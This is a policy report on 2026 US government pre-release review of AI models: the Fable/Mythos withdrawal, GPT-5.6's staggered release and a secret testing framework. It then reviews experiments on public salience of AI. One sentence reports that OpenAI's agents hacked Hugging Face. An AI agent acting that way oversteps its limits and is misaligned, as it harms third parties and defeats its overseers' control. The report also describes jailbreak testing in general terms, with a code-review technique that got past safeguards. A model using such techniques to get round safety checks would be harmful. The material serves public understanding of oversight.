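Later that month, Narayan (2026) told the chair of another committee that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Ministers had been similarly vague about copyright in 2025, but the Lords could then refuse to pass a bill until the government accepted a deadline. Onwurah could ask for a reply by 18 September but had no bill to delay if the reply was inadequate.

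## Government access to AI models before release

American and British officials can usually test an AI model before its release only if the developer agrees. In June 2026, American officials found ways to insist on access. The Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its two most capable models, and two weeks later the White House got OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Officials then finished a framework for reviewing future models but refused to publish it. These decisions concern severe risks more directly than the disputes over data centres or copyright do, but few voters seem to have followed them.

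### From the 2024 agreements to the June order

Testers want to know how a model could be misused, so they may ask it to find flaws in software or break into a simulated computer network. They also try to "jailbreak" it, or get past the safeguards that make it refuse dangerous requests. A narrow jailbreak works for a few kinds of dangerous request, while a universal one works for a wide range. It is best to find such problems before release, because criminals can misuse a model as soon as they have access to it.

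In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, a small body within the Commerce Department, access to major new models before and after release. Later that year the institute and its British counterpart published joint reports describing their tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 and the results. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, but it continued to test models.

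After Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its new model Mythos was unusually good at hacking, the White House drafted an executive order on such models. President Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but changed his mind hours beforehand, reportedly because his former AI adviser David Sacks had raised concerns, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a briefing by the lobbying firm BGR. Earlier drafts reportedly gave the government 90 days with a new model. The version Trump signed in private on 2 June allows up to 30 days, which the law firm A&O Shearman calls the most significant change.

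Under the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their cyber abilities. A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners". These organisations get early access partly to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. The 30 days end when the partners get the model, so the public may wait longer.

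Participation is formally voluntary. The order states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security, a law and policy site, pointed out that the administration could not lawfully have created such a requirement without an existing statute or a new one from Congress. Companies that take part get few protections. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog, officials need to share their assessments only "as appropriate" and have no deadline for responding, and developers can do little to challenge a designation.

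The order deals only with cyber abilities. It does not call for tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or might escape its developer's control, although CAISI may still test for both under its own agreements.

### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used a different power, export controls. On Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a directive that barred all foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version of the same model for the general public with more safeguards. The ban also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026).

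The firm had 90 minutes to comply, according to *Complaint* (2026), which the non-profit Protect Democracy later filed to obtain records about the government's AI programmes. Protect Democracy adds that officials had never before used this export control authority to restrict access to an AI model.

Officials gave no details of their concern in the letter, but Anthropic understood that they had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. Anthropic said that a demonstration had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known, and that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. The company wanted access to its model restored, and officials do not seem to have published their own evidence,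 so outsiders can't judge whether Anthropic played down the problem.

Anthropic said that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private organisations and its own staff had spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable's safeguards before the launch, and that none had found a universal jailbreak. The company also doubted that any developer could prevent all narrow jailbreaks, so a government that recalled models over them would halt nearly every launch.

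Late in June, officials let Anthropic give Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). They lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a letter in which Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said Anthropic had agreed in return to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

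Anthropic also trained new filters, which CAISI tested. According to CyberScoop, the filters block the reported techniques 99.9% of the time. But they will also flag harmless requests for coding help more often, which makes Fable less useful to people who defend computer systems.

Bove suggests that Anthropic had a financial reason to settle. Investors had valued it at $965 billion in May, and it was preparing to list its shares. Few buyers would like the government to be able to switch off the company's main products at any time.

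### The limited release of GPT-5.6

On 25 June, while Fable was still unavailable, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved partners at first. This was the first time the government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI complied the next day and gave about 20 organisations access, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. OpenAI did not name them.

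Officials approved customers case by case, and reportedly wanted to give intelligence agencies time to identify threats before hostile governments and criminals could use GPT-5.6 (TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*). Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's case. But Sam Altman called the limited release "bad news" when he announced it, and the company said such a process should not become the "long-term default", according to the risk analysis firm RANE (2026). The administration reportedly approved a broad launch on 8 July, 12 days after the preview.

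### Licensing in practice

In *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. Adam Conner runs technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, which published his fuller argument in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He accepts that no single step amounts to a licence. But the government now sets the standards, decides who gets a model early and tells the company when it may launch. OpenAI agreed to a "voluntary" request two weeks after seeing what happened to Anthropic.

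Some conservatives agree. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post published on 26 June, says its author predicted when Trump signed the order that it would lead to involuntary approval in practice.

The case for calling the framework a licence is strong but incomplete. A licence is normally something a developer must have before selling anything, and nobody has shown that companies must submit their models. Both disputes also took place before the framework existed. However, according to a Politico report that Bove cites, Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, and his company then lost access to its own product. The government's later court filings mention emails and a letter, dated between 25 June and 17 September, that told developers which partners could have a model early, so officials continued to vet early users well after the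 June disputes.

Since a developer earns little from a model until it launches, officials could use a review to demand unrelated concessions. Lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) raised this possibility in June, and the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, fears that an administration could use its leverage to restrict speech. Conner imagines officials giving the Republican National Committee early access to a powerful model before an election and denying it to the Democrats. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened, but under the present rules the public might never find out if it did.

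A formal licence might suit the companies better, because a statute could set criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal. Anthropic said in its June statement that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Saif Khan, a former adviser to the Biden administration, described the actual arrangement as an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", according to PYMNTS.

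### What outsiders cannot learn

Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that officials finished the framework by its 1 August deadline but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. One official told reporters that just because something is unclassified does not mean "we are going to broadcast" it. Participating companies could read it, and the AI Now Institute lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among them.

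Protect Democracy requested the records under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. The government soon released 132 pages, which revealed very little, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). The two sides then agreed on a narrower request, but the government still declined to produce the key documents (The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). On 30 October it withheld all 30 records it had found, including the seven-page framework, but had to provide an index briefly describing each one. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the index.

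| Subject | What is public | What is secret |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | They measure cyber abilities | The tasks and the scoring |
| Threshold | The NSA's director decides | How capable a model must be to count |
| Terms | Up to 30 days of access for the government | The developers' duties, and what happens if officials find a danger |
| Trusted partners | Officials choose them using customer lists from the companies | Their names and the criteria |
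| Benefits for developers | They see the framework and help choose partners | Any promise of quick approval or protection from export controls |

Even some companies may not know what they get in return. In July, Law360's *Trump's AI Cyber Directive Leaves Cos. Guessing At Upside* reported that uncertainty about the trade-offs raised doubts that the voluntary approach would work.

Conner also asks whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with other governments. This matters to Britain's AI Security Institute, which relies on American developers for access.

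There are good reasons to keep part of this secret. If officials published the tests, a developer could train its model to do well on them without making it safer. Foreign intelligence agencies might infer from the threshold which abilities the NSA worries about most, and a list of organisations with early access would give them targets to hack. Companies may also be more open with officials who protect their trade secrets. The government's formal grounds for secrecy include commercial confidentiality and "grave damage to national security".

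These reasons apply much better to the tests than to the procedure. The public could know how long a review takes, whether a company can appeal and who makes the final decision without learning anything about how to attack a computer. Tech Policy Press proposes keeping the technical benchmarks classified while publishing a simpler measure of computing power or capability, so that developers know whether they face a review. Protect Democracy has not asked for the classified tests or thresholds either. One exemption the government invoked for the framework covers only classified information, which is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August.

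Secrecy about the government's review also makes it harder for safety researchers to help. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July, the company published a 37-page report. Two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their analysis of about 1,300 records of the agents' actions the same day. Other developers could learn from both reports within about six weeks of the attack. But as Protect Democracy complains, none of these researchers can tell whether the government's review would catch a model that behaves this way.

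### Which insiders win in quiet

The drafting of the order partly fits Culpepper's theory that business does best in quiet, because Sacks objected privately and the government then got less time with each model. But most of the review process survived, and the companies fared much worse in the following weeks. Anthropic lost its best products for almost three weeks without prior public debate, and OpenAI gave up its planned launch. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reported that the industry had bet heavily on Trump's hands-off approach and that some people in it now longed for regulation like Biden's.

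The managers in Culpepper's book had influence partly because officials relied on their expertise, but national security officials have more expertise of their own. Although developers know their models best, the NSA knows more about foreign hackers and does not have to show anyone its tests. The Commerce Department could also act by sending a letter, without first persuading Congress or a judge.

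Low public attention therefore seems to favour whichever insiders have the information and power to act. These are often businesses, but in Denmark they were strong unions, and in this case they were security officials. The administration may still have been partly punishing Anthropic, which was already fighting the Pentagon in court. The similar request to OpenAI, which was on better terms with the government, suggests that security was a real concern too.

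The lack of publicity also favoured some businesses over others. The largest developers can read the framework and suggest customers for early access, while a start-up cannot tell whether a competitor is already using a model the start-up has never seen. Foreign customers had no say. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called Washington's power to cut off access a "kill switch".

### Why the withdrawal did not become a lasting issue

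AI was still nowhere near the top of the public's concerns in Gallup's July survey on the country's most important problem, even after the sudden recall of Anthropic's model, which the company said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The survey doesn't show how many people had noticed the recall, and there does not seem to be a poll about it or a systematic count of the news coverage. CBS News was still covering AI policy on 10 September, when it published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

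Most users lost little because Anthropic's other models continued to work, competitors offered alternatives, and Fable returned before many people would have needed to change their habits. The government said it was preventing a harm, so reporters had no victim to interview.

It was also hard to say who was in the wrong. People who worry about dangerous AI had reason to welcome a government willing to stop a release, even if they disliked how it did so. Opponents of regulation disliked the intervention, but it came from an administration that many of them supported. Once the two sides had settled, neither gained much by continuing to argue in public.

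Lawyers could examine OpenAI's Pentagon contract critically because the company had published some of the wording, but nobody outside the process can do this with the framework. While it stayed secret, reporters had little new to write about, and politicians could complain about the secrecy but could not easily demand changes to a particular clause. Some members of Congress had bills that would make testing compulsory, but no imminent vote forced the administration to defend its approach. In Britain, the House of Lords had forced ministers to defend theirs on copyright.

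### Enforcement and the effect on risk

Public attention came after the main decisions and does not seem to have changed them. The lawsuit produced a useful list of what the government is withholding, but nobody has reported that it changed the framework. The terms did move away from what the companies wanted, because security officials wanted something else.

Anthropic's commitments are binding in the sense that the Commerce Department can enforce them by bringing back the controls. The government has accepted no comparable obligation. The executive order gives companies no rights they can enforce in court, and the public can't check whether officials tested a model properly or at all. The main weakness of Britain's voluntary agreements is that a company can withdraw. Withdrawal would now be risky for an American developer, but American officials could be lenient with a favoured company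 without anyone noticing.

Any reduction in risk falls under frontier safety. Early access can give defenders time to repair important software before attackers get the same abilities, and Fable's new filters make one kind of misuse harder. The withdrawal may also have done harm. CyberScoop links the jailbreak to a report by Amazon. If reporting a flaw can take a model off the market within hours, companies that find flaws may hesitate to tell the government. Whether the benefits outweigh the harm depends mostly on how good the secret tests are.

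Congress's intelligence committees already question officials about secret programmes behind closed doors. They could ask which models the NSA had tested, what it found and whether it treated every developer alike, without making the answers public. According to Conner, several senators had written to the administration by August asking for information about the framework. Conner wanted Congress to hold hearings as soon as its summer recess ended.

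## What experiments show about what makes people care about AI

The withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable model caused little lasting public reaction, while sexual deepfakes and local data centres caused a great deal. These episodes differ in so many ways that comparing them can't establish which feature made people care. Survey experiments can give better evidence by dividing people into groups at random, showing each group a different text and asking everyone the same questions. If the groups' answers differ by more than chance would explain, the different texts are probably the cause.

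Most of these experiments measure opinions, such as whether people think the government should regulate an industry. Fewer measure how important the issue is to people, and very few record what people do afterwards.

### A politician's speech about AI and jobs

For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. About 3,300, the control group, read nothing. The others each read one of three short speeches by a fictitious politician. The optimistic speech predicted that automation and AI would raise productivity and create new jobs. The pessimistic speech predicted that they would reduce jobs and wages and mostly benefit "tech tycoons". The balanced speech mentioned both possibilities.

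In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation. Respondents could also choose to support an optimistic, balanced or pessimistic petition on Change.org, or none, and 45% of the control group said they would sign one. The speeches changed both figures as follows, in percentage points.

| Speech | Wanted politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
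| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +0.8, which could be chance |

The paper's results support a narrower claim than its subtitle, "Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential". People became less willing to sign after reading that AI would be good for them or that nobody knows what it will do. A warning had no clear effect on the whole sample. Among people over 65, the warning raised willingness to sign by almost 7 points, but the researchers examined many subgroups, so a few large differences could arise by chance.

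The fall in willingness was also largest in the United States, at about 5 points for both the optimistic and the balanced speech. In Germany and Italy, the fall was smaller and could be due to chance. All three speeches ended with the politician promising to deal with the problem, which may have made a petition seem less necessary. A campaigner who wanted signatures would more likely say that the people in charge were doing nothing.

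The effects on opinion did not last. About two months later, the researchers questioned 2,991 of the same people again and found no remaining differences between the groups. The experiment tested only a single reading of one speech, which is much weaker exposure than a political campaign.

Battiston and colleagues think their results help explain why politicians rarely talk about AI. Their evidence that AI was not a prominent issue comes from the leading parties' election programmes and their leaders' Facebook posts, so it describes what politicians talked about more directly than what voters cared about. The November 2026 ballot measures on data centres and Hinojosa's campaign for governor of Texas make that description look out of date, at least for the United States.

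The ballot results show that an AI-related issue can mobilise people when the complaint is local and the vote has consequences. However, AI was still not one of the country's top issues, and data centres raise questions about electricity and land that the speeches did not mention. The results fit the experiment better than the paper's subtitle suggests, because the campaigns against data centres used warnings, the only kind of message that did not make people less willing to sign.

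### Real stories about corporate scandals

The speeches described an economic trend rather than wrongdoing by a particular company. Culpepper and Lee's experiments use news stories about real misconduct. *Banklash*, by Culpepper, Jung and Lee, began with a survey of 27,673 people in Australia, France, Germany, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States in early 2020. More than 17,000 of them then took part in the first experiment. The control group read ordinary business news about a company such as Office Depot, while other groups read one of several versions of a story about a scandal at a major bank in their country. The American story was about Wells Fargo.

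Everyone then answered six questions about financial regulation, which the researchers combined into a scale from 1 to 5.

| Version of the scandal | Increase in support for regulation |
|---|---|
| Plain account of what the bank did | 0.10 |
| With comments from a left-wing party | 0.10 |
| With comments from a right-wing party | 0.13 |
| With an account of the bank's close ties to government | 0.12 |
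| Told through one victim's experience | 0.11 |

An increase of 0.10 is equivalent to one reader in ten moving up a full point and the rest not moving. That is small for a single person but could matter across an electorate. The differences between the versions are small enough that they could be due to chance.

Lee told Grossmann that the result for victims contradicted a strong hunch of his, based partly on his earlier work as a political organiser. Many campaigners probably share that hunch, but the experiment is good evidence that a personal story does little to increase readers' support for regulation. Even the plain American version, though, described how Wells Fargo had mistreated its customers, so the experiment doesn't show that scandals increase support just as much when there are no victims.

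Everyone in the experiment was also shown the article. Outside an experiment, an editor has to decide to run the story and a reader has to decide to read it, and an identifiable victim may make both more likely. This would explain why victims seemed so important in the Grok scandal and the copyright dispute but added almost nothing in the experiment.

A second experiment later in 2020 used scandals at different banks. The pooled effect was 0.06, about half as large as in the first experiment. It appeared in Australia, France and Britain but not in Germany, Switzerland or the United States. The researchers partly blame the heated election campaign that September for the lack of an effect in the United States. A scandal therefore tends to increase support for regulation, but campaigners can't count on any particular scandal to do so.

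Neither bank experiment tested whether readers came to see regulation as more important. Some political scientists think the importance a person attaches to an issue is fairly stable, because it is tied to their identity and social position. Others find that it changes with news coverage. Culpepper, Lee and Shandler (2026), in *In the Metaverse, Politicians Can Hear You Scream*, tested whether coverage of the Cambridge Analytica scandal had this effect in France, Germany, Britain and the United States. In all four countries, people who read news coverage of the scandal became more supportive of regulating technology companies and considered the issue more important. Those who considered it more important were also more willing to take political action on it.

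This is probably the most relevant experiment for AI, because it concerns a technology company and measures salience directly. But people read about the scandal only once, years after it happened. The link between salience and willingness to act is also a correlation, which may exist because people who are already politically active react more strongly to such stories.

The Exxon experiment shows why it matters to measure opinion and salience separately. American Democrats who read about Exxon's climate research wanted more regulation but did not come to see climate change as more important. In Europe, both support for regulation and the importance people gave to climate change increased. Culpepper told Grossmann that Americans had less built-up anger towards fossil fuel companies than Europeans did, so there was less for the story to stir up.

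Anger may also explain much of the effect of the other scandals. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, the bank experiments confirmed that scandal coverage works partly by making people angry, and the Cambridge Analytica study found the same. This evidence is weaker than the rest because the researchers could randomly assign which articles people read, but not who became angry. Readers who became angry may have differed from the others in ways that also made them favour regulation.

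In *Media effects revisited*, Culpepper, Lee and Shandler tested whether people of different parties can react to the same scandal, the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. They first surveyed more than 2,000 Americans just after the collapse. Democrats who had heard about it supported more regulation of cryptocurrency than Democrats who had not, but Republicans did not show this pattern. Then, in an experiment with 968 other people, some read an article that combined the explanations in left-leaning and right-leaning media and carried no news outlet's logo. Reading it raised support for regulation only among Republicans, by 0.23 points on a five-point scale. Democrats already averaged about 4.2, which left little room for an increase.

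Republicans' usual reaction therefore seems to have depended at least partly on the account their news sources gave them. This suggests that an AI scandal could still unite people who distrust each other's politicians, if they hear roughly the same explanation of what went wrong. No comparable experiment seems to have used a scandal at an AI company.

### Extinction, jobs and children

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three experiments in which 10,800 people in the United States and Britain saw headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, such as bias or lost jobs, which were the larger concern throughout. AI safety campaigners disagree about whether to talk about human extinction, and these results count against one objection, that such warnings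 make people forget about nearer problems.

These results are good evidence that warnings of extinction don't crowd out other concerns in people's minds. The concerns could still compete elsewhere, because newspapers have limited space and a legislator with time for only one AI bill has to choose what to put in it.

Another objection is that warnings of extinction don't lead people to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans to compare 18 messages on six themes. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four of the messages and chose the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs ranked first, followed by those about children. Extinction ranked last overall and was among the weakest themes in most groups.

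The researchers suggest several reasons: people avoid thinking about their own death, underestimate how quickly something can grow when each advance speeds up the next, and find it hard to relate to a danger nobody has experienced. The experiment does not test these explanations. It also can't show that warnings of extinction have no effect, because the method only ranks messages. Someone who found all 18 persuasive would still have to call some of them the least compelling.

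Each theme had only three messages, so one awkward sentence can also greatly affect a theme's result. The mental health theme did poorly largely because of a single message about a chatbot that was a good therapist until it made the user doubt what was real. The researchers work for organisations that campaign or advise on such issues, so they had a practical interest in finding messages that work. A replication by other researchers would be useful, though this interest is no reason to dismiss the ranking.

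In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people rarely connected the risk AI posed to their own jobs with political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. This may help explain why the pessimistic speech about jobs made more people want government intervention but did not clearly make people more willing to sign a petition.

Social Change Lab's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a funding proposal from a British research group, planned experiments to compare messages in Britain and the United States. The group's British trial, published in March 2026, randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms from AI and measured their willingness to act. Environmental harm scored highest, at 100 on the trial's index, compared with 58 for job loss and 14 for human extinction. The scores appear to be relative to the most effective message, so 14 does not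 mean that 14% of readers would act.

The British and American studies found similar results on extinction but less similar results on jobs. They tested different messages, with different methods, in different countries, so it is hard to say why the results on jobs differ more. It is safer to conclude that concrete harms tend to motivate people more than extinction does, but the best example depends on the audience.

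The message tests show that a sentence or two rarely motivates most people, but a long explanation can persuade an interested audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that a talk and discussion at Harvard raised the audience's median estimate of the risk from advanced AI, if its development continued unimpeded, from 50% to 70%. Afterwards, 96% agreed that the risk should be a global priority. People who knew less about the subject beforehand changed their estimates more. However, the study had no control group, and people who attend such a talk and start with an estimate of 50% are hardly typical voters.

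Frontier safety campaigners can also talk about dangers other than extinction. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well with Trippenbach's respondents, especially with Trump voters and the oldest groups. Neither study included a theme on cyberattacks, though an attack on a hospital's computers would be a more familiar danger than extinction.

### Beliefs about winners, losers and right and wrong

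People already have beliefs about AI when they read about it. In *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, Borwein, Magistro and colleagues asked 6,056 Americans and Canadians what AI would do to prices, product quality and jobs. Grouping people statistically by the pattern of their answers, they found four sets of beliefs. According to Dolan (2026), in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, a large share of people expected AI to harm consumers and replace workers. These people preferred policies that would delay job losses, while the optimists preferred policies that help workers adapt, such as retraining.

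The beliefs also followed party lines. This is compatible with Pew's finding that half of Americans agreed with neither party on AI policy, because someone may share most of their party's views on business and regulation and still not know, or not like, what it proposes for AI. The survey shows that politicians have divisions to exploit, but it was not an experiment, so it can't show what would happen if they tried.

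Battiston and colleagues discuss two other studies. In one, Massimo Anelli and others showed workers videos of AI models performing the most frequent core task in their occupation. The workers became more supportive of taxing automation and regulating AI, but not of ordinary redistribution. In the other, candidates who promised to protect workers gained less support when the threat was AI or automation than when it was companies moving jobs abroad. So making the threat personal can increase support for regulation, but politicians may gain less from promising protection against AI than against more familiar threats.

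Some people oppose AI less because of its consequences than because they believe it is wrong. Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* summarises research by de Mello and others, who analysed 69,890 news headlines from 2018 to 2024. The headlines described AI in moral terms slightly more often than genetically modified food or vaccines, and this moral language increased most sharply within weeks of ChatGPT's release.

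In surveys of representative samples of Americans, most people who opposed AI said they would not change their minds even if it proved safe and beneficial. Those who objected to AI in art, law or romantic companionship tended to object to it in the other two areas as well, which may reflect one general attitude. An increase of one standard deviation in the strength of people's moral objections predicted 42% less use of AI.

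The 42% is a correlation, so it doesn't show that moral objections caused people to avoid AI, although the researchers recorded some of the objections more than a year before the behaviour. The finding about fixed views covers only opponents, who may be wrong about what would change their minds, since nobody has yet shown them an AI that is proven safe.

If the researchers are right, these opponents would be unusually persistent, which could keep an issue in public debate after news coverage fades. They would also be hard to satisfy. A town that objects to its electricity bills may accept a data centre if the company pays for the power, but a person who thinks AI is morally wrong would refuse the same offer. That person may also care little about the exact terms of a safety audit.

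### From an opinion to an act

A respondent can support regulation with one click, but to act on that support they have to notice the issue unprompted, find the time and believe that acting will make a difference. They may also expect others to do the work, since everyone benefits from a better law whether or not they campaigned for it.

Almost 43% of Battiston's full sample said they would sign a petition, but only 320 people, about 3%, did so on the website. Part of the gap comes from the survey's design. The researchers had wanted to show the petition link as soon as people agreed to sign, but the polling company only allowed it at the end of the survey. In Social Change Lab's trial, more than a quarter of participants signed a real petition, so signing depends on convenience as well as conviction.

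The petition results also can't show whether any speech changed behaviour, because the researchers could not link signatures on the website to the speech each person had read. The reported falls of about 3 points refer to what people said they would do.

A message that makes someone more hostile to AI companies may not change which candidate they choose unless it also makes the issue more important to them. Culpepper and Lee cite research that found far-right parties grew because voters came to see immigration as more important, not because they became more opposed to it.

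In a British survey of 2,055 adults in June 2026, 42% said they deliberately limited their AI use, mainly because of privacy and security (King's College London, *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use*). But a company may not notice that someone uses its product a little less, and a politician won't. Boycotts like QuitGPT have more influence because people leave at the same time and give the same reason.

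Attending a hearing takes much more effort. A resident has to learn the date, give up an evening and perhaps speak in front of neighbours. But even a small share of the town can make a council nervous. In a town of 10,000 adults, a message that brought 1% of them to a meeting would fill the room with 100 people but barely change the average survey answer. Most experiments report averages, so their results may not reveal the messages that matter most in local politics.

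### Features that raise attention and features no one has tested

The evidence is strongest for opinions and thinnest for behaviour, as a comparison by type of outcome makes clear.

| Feature | Opinions | Importance of the issue | Willingness to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real story of a company's wrongdoing | More support for regulation in most countries | Rose after Cambridge Analytica, but not among Americans after Exxon | Higher among people who considered the issue more important |
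| One victim's experience | No clear gain over the plain story | Not measured | Not measured |
| Threat to jobs | More support for intervention | Not measured | Ranked first in the American message test, but a speech had no clear effect |
| Human extinction | More worry about catastrophe | More people at one Harvard event called it a priority | Last in the American and British tests |
| Reassurance about AI | Less support for intervention | Not measured | Fell, mainly in the United States |

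None of these studies tested the effect of secrecy, although it was part of many of the disputes over AI. People usually learned about the secrecy together with something else they disliked, such as a tax break or higher bills, so they might have objected just as strongly if officials had announced the same terms openly.

A survey experiment could test whether secrecy itself makes people care more about a deal. Every participant would read about the same data centre, with the same tax break and water use. Half would also read that officials had signed an agreement to keep the talks secret. Researchers would then ask participants to rank the issue against others and offer them a chance to send a comment to a real official. If secrecy itself matters, those told about the secrecy agreement should rank the issue higher and send more comments.

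Repeated coverage also needs testing, because a single article in a private survey can't reproduce a real scandal, which lasts for weeks and shows people that their neighbours are angry too. The experiments don't vary whether people still have a chance to change the decision, either. Researchers could send leaflets to randomly chosen streets before a zoning vote, some giving only the facts about a project and others adding the date of the hearing, and then count who attends.

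## Whether public attention makes AI safer

People who want strong AI rules disagree about whether public attention helps. Some hope that voters will force politicians to act, while others fear that politicians will respond with crude measures. Both sides often fail to distinguish between weakening AI companies, producing new laws and reducing severe harm. Public attention may weaken AI companies without producing a new law, as in the defeat of the moratorium on state laws. It may also produce a law that does little about severe harm, like the EU's ban on nudification apps.

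### Leicht's case for keeping frontier safety quiet

In *Seductive Salience*, Anton Leicht (2026) argues against seeking public attention for frontier safety. Leicht expects that once AI has the public's attention, politicians will follow the public's mood about other issues rather than its views on AI policy. Many campaigners assume politicians will follow those views.

Leicht starts from the premise that it is hard to see what AI is doing. Its benefits mostly arrive indirectly, such as through higher productivity, so people rarely give AI the credit. Job losses in one town are much easier to notice. The most severe risks are also hard to see, because things may go well until they suddenly go wrong. Many of AI's critics also think it is a scam, so they are unlikely to worry about how powerful it is. Leicht thinks that once AI is a major political subject, voters will blame it for unemployment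 and cultural changes whether or not it caused them.

Politicians then connect AI to whatever they already campaign on. Bernie Sanders came to AI from his long fight against corporations, and Josh Hawley from his dislike of the big technology companies. What they can achieve depends on whether voters accept the connection and how angry voters are about the older grievance, neither of which has much to do with how dangerous the models are. Support for an AI law could therefore fade in a good year for the economy, even as the risk grew.

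This matters less for issues that need public attention or will attract it anyway. Congress is unlikely to redistribute much money to people who lose their jobs to AI unless voters demand it. In both cases, Leicht advises people to prepare workable proposals early, so that politicians can adopt them later. For example, someone who wants to tax the gains from AI could persuade populists that a higher corporate income tax is as popular as a special tax on AI use, and better policy.

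Public attention also works well for blocking proposals, because opponents don't have to agree on an alternative. Leicht's example is the moratorium on state AI laws, which musicians in Nashville and people worried about extinction could both oppose.

Leicht would keep an issue quiet when a slightly wrong policy could be worse than none, as he thinks is true of frontier safety and international treaties. A heavy-handed rule on releasing models, for instance, could lead developers to use their best models only inside the company, where the public has even less control over them. Legislators might also write a rule around a technical detail that soon stops mattering. Leicht thinks the industry and its critics can still compromise on these issues while few voters are watching, and he suggests that both sides use their political money to encourage politicians to talk about other issues.

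Some issues need both precision and public pressure. Leicht accepts that if companies resist all regulation, their critics have good reason to go to the public. He therefore urges companies to accept reasonable rules now rather than face worse ones from angry voters later.

But this means his quiet strategy depends on other people campaigning in public. Companies would compromise because they expect public anger, so someone has to give them reason to expect it. Proposals to override state laws, for instance, included audits or independent evaluators only after the 2025 moratorium had failed. If every safety campaigner had kept quiet, the companies would have had less reason to offer anything.

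### The case for going to the public

Companies also have more access to officials than their critics do when few people are watching. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* cites a count by Corporate Europe Observatory of 97 meetings on AI that senior European Commission officials held in 2023. Industry took part in 84 of them, civil society groups in 12 and academics in one. Google alone had ten. Meetings don't necessarily bring influence, and the EU still adopted its AI Act the next year. But people absent from most of the meetings will struggle to correct the detailed wording that Leicht cares about.

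Anthropic confidentially gave a few congressional offices a precise draft bill, which is roughly the kind of work Leicht recommends. But some of the bill's precise provisions protected developers, and safety advocates could press for changes because someone had leaked the draft.

Research on lobbying partly supports the idea that attention weakens companies. *Corporate Power Beyond Lobbying*, an essay in the journal *American Affairs*, summarises several studies. Mark Smith examined more than 2,000 issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce, a business association, had taken a position, and found that the Chamber tended to lose unless public opinion was on its side. Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed nearly a hundred randomly chosen lobbying issues and found almost no relationship between money and policy change.

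Critics of AI companies may still have reason to worry about being outspent, despite the second finding. One reason for that finding is that American policy rarely changes, which favours whoever likes the present rules. Developers face few federal safety rules, so they usually only need Congress to do nothing. They failed when they needed Congress to act to override state laws.

The essay also stresses structural power, the influence firms have because governments depend on them. In the 2008 financial crisis, governments and central banks designed bank rescues themselves, often against the wishes of individual banks. Public attention probably does more to weaken lobbying than to reduce this dependence.

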